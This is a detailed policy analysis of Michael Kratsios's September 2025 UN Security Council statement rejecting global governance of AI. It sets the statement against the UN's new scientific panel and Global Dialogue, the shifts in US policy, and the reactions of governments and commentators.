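# Michael Kratsios's September 2025 UN statement rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI"

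## What the UN had set up on AI by September 2025, and how US policy had changed

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of artificial intelligence (AI). A month earlier the UN had created two bodies on AI, and it launched one of them the day after he spoke. Kratsios is US President Donald Trump's science adviser and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In Trump's first term, as deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, he announced American support for one of the first international sets of AI principles.

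Kratsios spoke in a debate at the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. The Council can make decisions that bind states, but holding a debate does not produce one. The new AI bodies were created by the General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states and whose resolutions on AI are recommendations, not law. "Global governance", the disputed term, can mean anything from voluntary principles and discussion forums to binding treaties, and speakers on all sides use it loosely.

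### From an advisory report to two new bodies

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, traces the UN's work on AI back to a 2020 roadmap on digital cooperation. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He recalled to the Security Council in December 2024, according to a UN transcript, that this entity would have run "internationally agreed frameworks and mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Governments did not create it, and what they agreed on in the two years after July 2023 was much smaller.

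The smaller version came from a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", in September 2024, after an interim version the previous December, according to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*. Much of the experts' case concerned which countries had a say. "Governing AI for Humanity" found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none. The experts recommended a scientific panel, similar to existing arrangements for assessing climate change and atomic radiation. They also wanted a recurring policy dialogue that would use the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the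 Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

Governments took up both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN declaration. Paragraph 56, which the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits states to establish the panel and initiate the dialogue within the United Nations. Guterres later called the Compact the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance, a slight overstatement because Argentina had disassociated itself from the Pact and its annexes.

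The Compact left most practical questions open, including who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, and what the dialogue would produce. Spain and Costa Rica led about eight months of negotiations on these points. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

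### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 seats. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

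The panel's job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one summary report a year, along with optional thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a risk is serious but not which law to pass. Its co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. In September 2025 the panel had been created but had no members. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to a United Nations meeting summary.

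The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside larger UN events in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The agenda in the resolution covers safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, human oversight, open-source software and open models, and the compatibility of national approaches. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from the digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital, classes the Dialogue as a "discussion forum".

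The resolution does not allow either body to make rules, license models, inspect companies or penalise states. Paragraph 8 comes closest, and the American delegation objected to it in particular. It tells the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. They would be far from rules, but governments would have to negotiate the text, and negotiated UN language tends to reappear in later UN texts.

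The budget was also small. Before the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, a Secretariat official told it that the parts the UN could already price would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). Those figures excluded travel, which voluntary contributions would fund, and several meetings whose cost the UN could not yet estimate.

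The preamble limits the resolution, the panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The Security Council, where Kratsios made his statement, deals with peace and security, so its subject matter overlapped rather little with that of the new bodies. On the day of adoption, Russia's delegate stressed that military AI was excluded and said military questions belonged in other forums, such as the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

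### US policy from 2019 to July 2025

The first Trump administration had backed international AI principles. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China, adopted principles on trustworthy AI. Kratsios announced US support at the OECD's meeting in Paris, according to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*. An opinion article in The Hill quotes him calling the moment "a historic step". Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but credited the American signature to his influence.

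The reasons officials gave in 2019 make the later change look less abrupt. Writing for the Commerce Department, Alexander (2019) reported in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that 42 countries had approved the OECD's AI principles, and she called this the first significant step in "a global approach on this issue". She wrote that the OECD was a good venue because its members shared democratic values and the United States could use it to promote a "pro-innovation agenda". Supporting voluntary principles among like-minded countries is compatible with distrusting the UN. The same administration welcomed the G20's nonbinding AI principles later in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, as CSIS recounts.

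In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 78/265, its first on AI. President Joe Biden's administration had proposed it, and more than 100 countries co-sponsored it. GZERO Media's *The UN’s AI resolution* reported that it included a pledge to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, said that technology with global impact "requires global action" and that all nations needed "a common set of understandings". The next administration objected in August 2025 to wording close to that last phrase. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the choice of the General Assembly as a way to have "a truly global conversation" and as part of restoring American leadership at the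 UN.

The high point came in December 2024, when the United States held the Security Council's rotating presidency and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a meeting on AI. Blinken listed what the United States had done or joined: voluntary commitments from American companies, a G7 code of conduct, a network of AI safety institutes, military guidelines supported by nearly 60 governments, and a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that it had signed with the European Union and nine other countries. He also spoke approvingly of the Global Digital Compact. He then said Council members should use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He proposed no text, mechanism or deadline, but he had asked the one UN body that can bind states to think about enforcement, nine months before Kratsios spoke there.

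The second Trump administration changed direction within weeks of taking office. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a nonbinding text that China signed. CSIS notes that American officials did not explicitly reject global governance then.

In July the White House published the government's AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), with an introduction signed by Kratsios and two other officials. In its third pillar, on international diplomacy and security, the White House listed bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies, naming the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. It objected that "too many of these efforts" had called for burdensome regulation, had called for vague codes of conduct promoting "cultural agendas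 that do not align with American values", or had involved Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The list notably includes the OECD, where Kratsios had celebrated six years earlier, and the G7, which has no Chinese member.

In the plan, the White House told the State and Commerce Departments to use American influence within such bodies to "vigorously advocate" for forms of AI governance that favoured innovation, reflected American values and countered the influence of authoritarian states. It also supported like-minded nations working together on AI. As of July 2025, then, official policy opposed one kind of international governance and sought to promote another.

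When the plan came out, Chilukuri and Depp (2025) and their colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated it. Michael Depp judged the passage "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down". He argued that American governments had long doubted that the UN should write enforceable rules for AI, especially on autonomous weapons, and had produced vague codes of conduct of their own. He is right about the long-standing reluctance on weapons, but Blinken's remark about enforcement and the March 2024 resolution are hard to fit into his account. The Biden administration tried to build AI norms through the UN, while the Trump administration was mainly concerned that others might build bad ones there.

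### The American position on 26 August 2025

Two weeks after the plan appeared, Kratsios used sharper language in a speech to Asia-Pacific governments in Incheon, South Korea, on 5 August (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). Most of the speech promoted American chips, models and cloud services. Near the end he said that progress lay in cooperation, political freedom and sovereignty, "not global governance and technocratic control".

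Three weeks later the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, as the United States did not ask for a vote. The American delegate then thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus" and gave a statement that drew heavily on the Incheon speech. The delegate repeated, almost word for word, its line about global governance and technocratic control and its warning that overregulation encourages centralization and censorship. The delegate added that the United States would "reject efforts by global bodies to assert undue influence over AI governance". The UN transcript is machine-generated and unofficial, so individual words may be wrong. For instance, it has "We'd reject" where the speaker may well have said "We reject".

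The delegate also said that the United States regarded the panel as a "non-binding" scientific process. On the Dialogue, the delegate argued that governments did not need to agree on areas of common understanding and that trying to do so would spoil an open discussion. The United States formally disassociated itself from references to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3. In July it had disassociated itself from an entire resolution on an international day, partly because it objected to the development goals, according to a United Nations summary.

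The United States let both AI bodies be created and put its own reading of their limits on the record. It did not disassociate itself from the whole AI resolution, as Argentina did, or force a vote on it, as it did that same morning on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions.

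Other delegations wanted more than they got, which gives some support to the American worry about where the process might lead. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for a "fair and inclusive international governance framework". Iran regretted that the Dialogue would not produce a negotiated outcome every two years. Russia wanted the International Telecommunication Union to play a key role in technical standards for AI, and China wanted the UN to lead on global AI governance.

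The American statement attracted little notice. The UN's press account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reported the lost vote but left out the statement. CSIS later dated the sharp break in US policy to the Security Council debate in September. By then Kratsios had been speaking against global governance for seven weeks, and an American delegate had already repeated the phrase in the General Assembly.

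## What Kratsios told the Security Council on 24 September 2025

South Korea held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2025 and used it to call an open debate on AI and international peace and security. President Lee Jae-myung chaired the debate, the Council's 10,005th meeting, on the afternoon of 24 September, during the week when heads of state come to New York for the General Assembly. According to the United Nations page for the meeting, one aim was to consider what role the Council should have in dealing with AI. Kratsios was therefore addressing a subject the hosts had set when he spoke about who should govern the technology.

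Secretary-General Guterres spoke first, followed by two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford. Kratsios spoke directly after Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, who had just backed a central role for the UN in AI governance. This order comes from the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), although NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* has Ma speaking after Kratsios. The American speech lasted less than five minutes, Steidler noted in *Kratsios On AI*.

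### "And" or "in"

Kratsios told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global ..." NBC News, Axios (2025), the Stimson Center (a Washington think tank) and Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, all quoted the sentence with this wording.

Two UN texts of the speech differ from these quotations by one word. The press release on the meeting, United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, and the automatic transcript both have "centralized control in global governance of AI", with "in" instead of "and".

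With "in", Kratsios objects only to central control, a feature that global governance might have. His objection would not apply to a looser arrangement, such as a forum where governments compare their laws. With "and", he also objects to global governance itself, a term speakers use so loosely that it can cover almost any shared arrangement on AI.

Even the version with "and" is narrower than it sounds, because Kratsios rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert" control and governance. An agreement that governments negotiate among themselves, with no organisation claiming authority over them, may not count as such an effort. "Centralized control and global governance" could also be two names for rule from above, since speechwriters often pair near-synonyms for emphasis. Kratsios did not define either term.

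Kratsios very probably said "centralized control and global governance", or at least meant to, although the UN press release and the speech-recognition transcript both have "in" instead of "and". The press officers and the software seem to have arrived at "in" separately, which is some evidence for it, since their texts differ elsewhere (the press release has "existential risks", the transcript "existential risk"). But an unstressed "and" between "control" and "global" sounds a lot like "in", and the software made much cruder mistakes that afternoon. It turned Yoshua Bengio into "Joshua Vencio", and Kratsios into both "Krachios" and "Krachulz". Both texts also carry a notice that they are not official records. And "centralized control in global governance" is strange English, because people normally assert control of something or over it.

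Even if Kratsios misspoke on the day, the American government later adopted the wording with "and". On 27 October 2025 its delegation prepared a statement for the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) describes American policy as rejecting all attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance over AI". It calls this the President's "clearly stated policy", although the words were nearly all Kratsios's. Kratsios had also spoken against global governance in Incheon in August, without tying it to centralization. By February 2026 he had shortened the line to "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

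Some of the coverage changed much more than one word. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that the United States "totally rejects" attempts to impose global governance on AI, omitting "centralized control." NBC News used "international AI oversight" in its headline, though Kratsios never mentioned oversight, and placed the event at the General Assembly rather than the Security Council. Klare read the sentence as rejecting any international oversight of military AI. Kratsios said "AI" without any qualifier, and much of the surrounding speech concerned productivity, science and trade, though Klare's reading is understandable given that the speech was to the Security Council.

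### The speech from start to finish

The speech runs to about 480 words in the automatic transcript, and the rejection comes a little past the middle. After thanking the hosts and the briefers, Kratsios said that the United States was committed to having the most innovative AI "ecosystem" in the world and that AI would define economic growth, national security and global competitiveness. He said the administration was responsible for making sure that AI benefited "all of our fellow citizens", protected their liberty and way of life, and kept the next generation safe. He thus framed the subject around Americans, rather than around humanity as Guterres had done, before he said anything about international bodies.

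He then introduced the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published two months earlier, and named its three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international AI diplomacy and security. The plan was the only policy document he mentioned.

Kratsios then turned to national security. He said that the United States would be at the forefront of developing and using the most advanced models against security threats, and that these models would help soldiers and political leaders decide faster and understand events better. He also warned that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence, create destabilizing effects, and reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". Arms-control specialists commonly worry about the first two. For example, if AI made one country think it could find and destroy another's weapons before they were used, the threat of retaliation would deter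 an attack less reliably.

Kratsios offered only domestic measures against these dangers. He said the United States was resolved that AI in national security should meet the highest standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency "found in the laws of the United States", and he praised American companies for making AI more reliable. He did not mention international law, autonomous weapons or human control over nuclear launches, all of which Guterres had raised. This is the weakest part of the speech, because American standards can restrain American forces but not a rival's, and whether the balance between two militaries is stable depends on both of them.

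Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" directly after his sentence about American companies, with no transition. In the next sentence, he said the "responsible diffusion" of AI would bring higher productivity, "empowered individuals" and scientific revolutions. He then gave his reasons for the rejection in only three sentences.

In the first, he said the path to that future lay not in "bureaucratic management" but with free and dutiful citizens, "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and nations that stayed independent and sovereign. NBC News quoted the beginning and end of this contrast but left out the middle. Without the mention of statesmen, Kratsios seems to set sovereignty against cooperation, whereas in the full passage he presented both as alternatives to bureaucracy.

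As his second reason, Kratsios said that broad overregulation "incentivizes centralization", stifles innovation and raises the danger that AI tools will serve "tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how one leads to the next, but the argument is familiar. Large firms can absorb the cost of complying with complicated rules more easily than small firms can, so heavy regulation tends to leave fewer developers. An authority that can license or forbid AI also has power over everyone who depends on it. If a few companies and officials control powerful AI, a government that wants to use it for repression or war has fewer people to win over or coerce.

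Both steps are plausible, but Kratsios gave no example of either, and the argument supports only part of his rejection. It applies to broad and excessive rules, while he rejected "all efforts" by international bodies, even modest ones. It also assumes that power would stay dispersed without such rules, whereas Bengio had warned the Council about an hour earlier that AI itself could give a few companies or countries a decisive advantage. Both men feared concentrated power but disagreed about where it would come from. Settling the matter would require comparing how much regulation concentrates the AI industry with how much the cost of chips and data centres already does, and Kratsios did not attempt that.

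Early in his argument, Kratsios attacked his opponents' motives, saying that "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" were dangers to progress and obstacles to using AI responsibly. Existential risk here means the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently escapes its control. Bengio, whom Kratsios had thanked by name three minutes earlier, had just told the Council that governments should plan for such outcomes even if they were unlikely.

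Kratsios attacked a fixation on existential risk and did not say that the risk was zero, though "so-called" leaves little doubt about his opinion of it. CSIS attributes the administration's stance on global governance partly to its scepticism about large-scale risks that would call for international rules. That makes sense. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten countries that had no say in building it, which is among the strongest reasons for wanting common rules, and someone who dismisses that danger has less reason to want them. But Kratsios did not answer Bengio's case, and his grouping of existential risk with climate policy and social equity reflected American domestic politics more than the evidence.

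He ended by saying that the United States wanted to make American AI "a global gold standard" and help allies and trade partners build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology". He pointed to President Trump's programme for exporting "full stack" packages, which combine everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. He said this could bring mutual prosperity and security "through dealmaking and diplomacy". He then called on all members of the Council "to do the same". If he meant exporting AI, the request is odd because it included China.

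The offer shows that the administration had a plan for spreading AI across borders. CSIS notes that Trump's July executive order on AI exports aimed at worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. A country that takes the package may get a working AI industry much sooner than it could build one alone, and can run the systems on its own soil under its own laws. But it would depend on foreign suppliers, whom Washington regulates, for replacements and upgrades. So "sovereign" in this passage means independent of international bodies, but not self-sufficient.

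### What Kratsios did not mention

Kratsios did not name the scientific panel or the Global Dialogue, although Guterres and Ma had both talked about them in the same meeting. He criticised "international bodies" without naming the United Nations, and the term could equally cover the OECD or a standards organisation. In its October statement, the delegation was more direct, calling efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" counterproductive.

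Kratsios did not announce any action, such as voting against a resolution, leaving a UN process, withholding money or boycotting the Dialogue. He also did not reject all international cooperation on AI or all regulation of it. He spoke favourably of diplomacy and of cooperation between statesmen, and he cited American law as the proper standard for military AI.

It is unclear whether Kratsios was rejecting the panel and the Dialogue, because "global governance" may or may not include bodies that only advise or discuss.

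### Trump's proposal and the State Department's statement

On 23 September, the day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic (Trump, 2025, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*). He announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since the 1970s but has no system for checking whether its members comply. Trump said the effort would involve "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and added, "Hopefully, the UN can play a constructive role".

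The proposal surprised specialists because the United States had rejected a draft protocol on verification in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss the subject since, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. *A very thin gruel, indeed* concludes from the change in Trump's pace and syntax that the announcement came from the prepared text, and so probably had the administration's backing, while the remarks that followed about AI being both promising and dangerous were improvised. Soon after expressing hope for a constructive UN, Trump complained that the organisation too often creates new problems instead of solving old ones, according to the automatic United Nations transcript.

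Very little came of the idea that autumn. The treaty's members met in Geneva from 8 December 2025, and the United States submitted no working paper on the initiative. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented it at a lunchtime side event. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in the treaty's information-sharing forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These are useful jobs, but they would mostly help governments carry out the treaty at home, and none would let an outsider establish that a country had no weapons programme. DiNanno mentioned verification in the final paragraph of his remarks, without connecting it to AI.

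The third American statement of that week came from the State Department. A spokesperson told NBC News that the United States supported "like-minded nations working together" on AI in line with shared values, and that its position in international bodies was to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that promoted innovation, reflected American values and countered authoritarian influence. Much of this repeats the AI Action Plan almost word for word. The State Department thus said it was advocating international governance of AI in international bodies in the same week that Kratsios totally rejected global governance of AI.

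The three statements are consistent if "global governance" in Kratsios's sentence means international organisations exercising authority over how countries develop and use AI. On that reading, the State Department was describing something else, an effort to persuade other governments to adopt approaches that Washington likes. Trump's proposal also fits, because it would use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons without regulating how models are built. In its October statement to the First Committee, the United States likewise rejected UN control of AI but said that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements, encouraged UN members to keep working on cybersecurity through the committee, and urged them to hold treaty violators to account.

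If "global governance" has its usual broad meaning, however, Kratsios contradicted the State Department, because governance approaches that many countries adopt through international bodies are a form of global governance. The verification system would also be hard to reconcile with his statement. For "everyone" to trust it, governments that distrust one another would have to agree on who builds the AI, what data it uses, how often it may be wrong and who may inspect it. Those agreements would be international rules for at least one AI system. In Geneva, a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked the American officials several such questions about how they would make sure the system worked and maintain confidence in it. According to The Trench, the officials sidestepped the questions.

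## How governments, UN officials and commentators responded

Guterres opened the Security Council debate by calling for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" for AI. Most of what he listed under that phrase concerned war, although the phrase suggests a worldwide regulator. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he wanted legal reviews of military AI, human accountability for its use and safeguards against misuse. His most concrete request was for governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and to conclude "a legally binding instrument by next year". He also asked them to use the Global Dialogue to shape "global norms" based on human rights. He named nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents where governments had agreed on rules and built institutions.

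Bengio, who briefed the Council next, wanted limits on AI in general. He said that about 200 experts, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had that week endorsed international "red lines", or limits that no developer or government may cross. They wanted governments to sign a binding agreement, with the red lines in effect by the end of 2026, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The group included senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio said that governments that distrust one another would need to verify such agreements, and that researchers were still developing the hardware and software for this. He also urged governments not to cede "national sovereignty" to AI companies or their models, whereas Kratsios, speaking later that afternoon, invoked sovereignty against international bodies.

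Several governments wanted the Security Council to do more. Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said it must "rise to govern the age of AI" as it had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons, Newsday reported. Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, wanted it to lead in keeping military AI under human oversight. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, called for a ban on applications without meaningful human control and said AI governance must be based on the UN's legitimacy. Denmark's representative, who spoke right after Kratsios, supported "a cohesive global framework for AI governance" and did not mention his speech.

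Speakers from poorer countries raised a problem that Kratsios had not addressed. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the AI regulations they needed. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". A government without the staff or laws to regulate AI may have to accept whatever terms foreign suppliers offer, even though it is formally free to set its own policy. A shared framework could at least give it rules to copy. The American export programme could give it working technology that it also needs, but Washington would probably set the rules.

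China's Ma Zhaoxu supported the UN "playing a central role in global AI governance" and welcomed both new bodies. He spoke before Kratsios, so he was not replying to him, contrary to NBC's account. He also criticised "unilateralism and protectionism" and "high fences around a small yard", referring to trade policy. CSIS takes these phrases as clear references to American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Like the United States, China had something to offer developing countries, and Ma promised them 200 training and support programmes on AI and the digital economy.

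Russia's delegate doubted that a subject as general as AI belonged in the Council. The delegate said Western states were overrepresented there and might impose "a narrow self-serving approach" on everyone else. The delegate called the regulatory system that some countries were promoting "dangerous and harmful" because it divided AI into good and bad uses, and asked who would decide which was which.

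Kratsios might have agreed with much of this, but Russia, unlike him, supported a "coordinating role" for the UN. It welcomed the panel and the Dialogue, and hoped for discussions based on respect for state sovereignty. The difference probably has more to do with the two countries' positions in the AI industry than with principle. Russia has few leading AI companies and gains from a forum in which every country has an equal say, while the United States has most of the leading companies and loses influence there.

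### The launch of the Global Dialogue

On the afternoon of 25 September, governments, companies and researchers gathered in the Trusteeship Council Chamber in New York to launch the Global Dialogue. The UN's concept note (2025) describes the launch as an informal meeting. The President of the General Assembly chaired it, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025).

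At the launch, Guterres called the Dialogue "the world's principal venue for collective focus on this transformative technology". He wanted it to promote safe AI systems, make national rules more compatible and encourage open innovation. He also opened the call for candidates for the scientific panel, which he described as an "early-warning system", and said he would begin consultations on a global fund to help countries build AI capacity. He said the Dialogue would complement existing work at the OECD and the G7.

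Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, defended the UN's role. He said AI was "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable" and that no country could deal with it alone, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his office's account, which does not mention the United States. He also said Spain had contributed 3 million euros to put the proposals into practice. That is about thirty times the highest annual cost the UN had been able to estimate in August.

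Sánchez compared the UN's task to its promotion of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency inspects nuclear facilities under agreements that governments accept, and it can report violations to the Security Council. Neither AI body has similar powers. The comparison helps Kratsios more than it helps the UN, because governments that hear it will reasonably wonder whether the Dialogue's supporters want such powers next.

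CSIS notes that the United States was absent from the launch. Kratsios had not announced a boycott the day before, so the absence may have been a protest or just a sign of low interest. Two American companies did take part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for narrowing the gap in AI capacity between countries and stressed the role of private investment in infrastructure. Meta called for governments and companies to cooperate, and encouraged other countries to follow the example of the American AI Action Plan.

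CSIS suggests that the companies saw a chance to build trust in AI, improve their reputations and find business. They evidently thought the Dialogue worth their time, but they may also have wanted to influence any future rules, so their attendance does not prove that they considered it harmless.

No American officials were listed as speakers at AI Safety Connect, an event held around the General Assembly to discuss red lines for AI. Panellists included policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India and participants from the Canadian and Chinese AI safety institutes, Axios reported. Nicolas Miailhe, one of the event's founders, wanted to move faster towards global governance "with full U.S. support". His chief of staff, Uma Kalkar, was less worried and said that Americans had attended the group's events, though they were not always from the government.

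### Whether the UN was moving into regulation

The UN's main rebuttal came from Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, who said it was a misrepresentation to describe the UN as moving into regulation. He also saw room for American leadership within an inclusive global process, according to Digital Watch. Gill repeated his position on regulation in May 2026, when he told a conference at Seattle University that AI governance was a "sovereign decision" and that the UN would not tell countries how to regulate, GeekWire (2026) reported.

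Gill is right about the two bodies, because the panel can only assess evidence and the Dialogue can only hold discussions. Organisers planned exchanges of "best practices and lessons learned" for the Dialogue's plenary sessions, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A week before the launch, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements "mostly powerless", though able to set important agendas.

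The Disruptive Competition Project's *UN Tech Policy in Review Ahead of 80th Year* stated that regulation remained the business of member states and that the UN could not impose binding requirements on new technologies. The technology-industry project would have good reason to warn its readers about a new regulator, but it saw none. Its claim about binding requirements is slightly too strong, because the Security Council can bind states, but the United States has a veto there. No proposal made on 24 September could have imposed AI rules on the United States without its consent, whether through the Council or through a treaty it had not joined.

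When addressing supporters, UN officials nevertheless presented the two bodies as a historic beginning rather than the modest forum they described to a critic. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, an article from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), quotes Gill calling them "building blocks of a new architecture for technology governance". UN News (2025) said the Dialogue would "foster common approaches", and at the launch Guterres spoke of innovation guided by "shared standards". These phrases do not describe regulation, but "building blocks" suggests that more parts will follow.

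Some participants in the debate had also sought binding international rules on AI, so Kratsios was objecting to real proposals. UN Secretary-General Guterres had asked for regulatory frameworks and a binding treaty on weapons, Mitsotakis wanted the Council to govern AI, and Bengio had promoted the red lines appeal. Kratsios was wrong only if he meant that the panel or the Dialogue already exercised centralized control, and he did not say that.

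Gill and the administration agree that national governments should regulate AI. The US government told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty" and offered to engage with other countries. They disagree about whether the UN should encourage governments to make their rules more alike. Guterres listed "aligning rules" among the Dialogue's goals, while the American delegate had argued in August that governments did not need to agree on common understandings.

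If many countries voluntarily adopt similar AI laws after discussing them at the UN, American companies will have to follow those laws when they sell there. The administration has reason to care about that, since similar laws could help or hurt those companies. Axios warned that companies operating globally would face different regimes and compliance costs. More compatible rules could reduce those costs, so an administration that wants to export American AI would benefit from some of what the Dialogue is meant to discuss.

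In the interview *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026), Gill said that AI governance had "now moved into more of a member state-owned approach" and hoped that more countries would lead parts of it. The word "now" suggests that governments had driven the approach less before. This fits the history, since Guterres welcomed the idea of an entity with monitoring functions in 2023 and governments then created something much weaker. American suspicion of the UN's ambitions therefore had some basis, but governments had already reduced those ambitions by the time Kratsios spoke.

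### Critics and supporters of the speech

CSIS attributes the American position mainly to the race with China. It says the administration thinks an international body governing AI would slow innovation and hinder the spread of American values. But under the AI Action Plan, officials were also supposed to counter Chinese influence inside international bodies. CSIS argues that Kratsios showed a resolve to minimise the role of those bodies altogether instead of leading them. The criticism is a good one, because a government has little chance of countering anyone at a meeting it doesn't attend.

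China had published its own plan for global AI governance in July, three days after the American plan, with the UN as the main venue. CSIS sees a "leadership vacuum" that China appears ready to fill, but also judges that the American rejection substantially reduces the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. If both judgments are right, China has gained a larger role in a less important forum. It would also share that forum with Western governments, which generally supported the Dialogue and, in Spain's case, helped negotiate it. China's best prospect is probably with developing countries, which want training and computing power and may later favor whoever offered them.

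Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, contrasted Kratsios with Lee Jae-myung and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, who both called for formal measures to control military AI. He also noted that the next day's meeting did not cover military AI. The American refusal is more serious for arms control than for civilian AI, because the Global Dialogue can still discuss civilian AI without the United States, but limits on military AI would mean little if one of the strongest military powers stayed outside them.

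In Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, the writer Robert Wright directly challenged the argument from sovereignty. He objected that Kratsios had not explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from disasters that begin abroad, such as a pandemic from a bioweapon designed with AI or a self-replicating cyberthreat. He also feared a war between the United States and China. As one country neared "superintelligence", he argued, the other would have a strong incentive to cripple its AI development, even by military force.

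Kratsios did not address these dangers, as Wright says, and borders would not stop them. Kratsios could reply that he had praised cooperation among statesmen, which would allow the United States and China to make an agreement without the UN. Trump had also proposed international action on bioweapons the day before Kratsios spoke. But a bilateral agreement on AI would still need limits and a way to check compliance, and Kratsios proposed neither.

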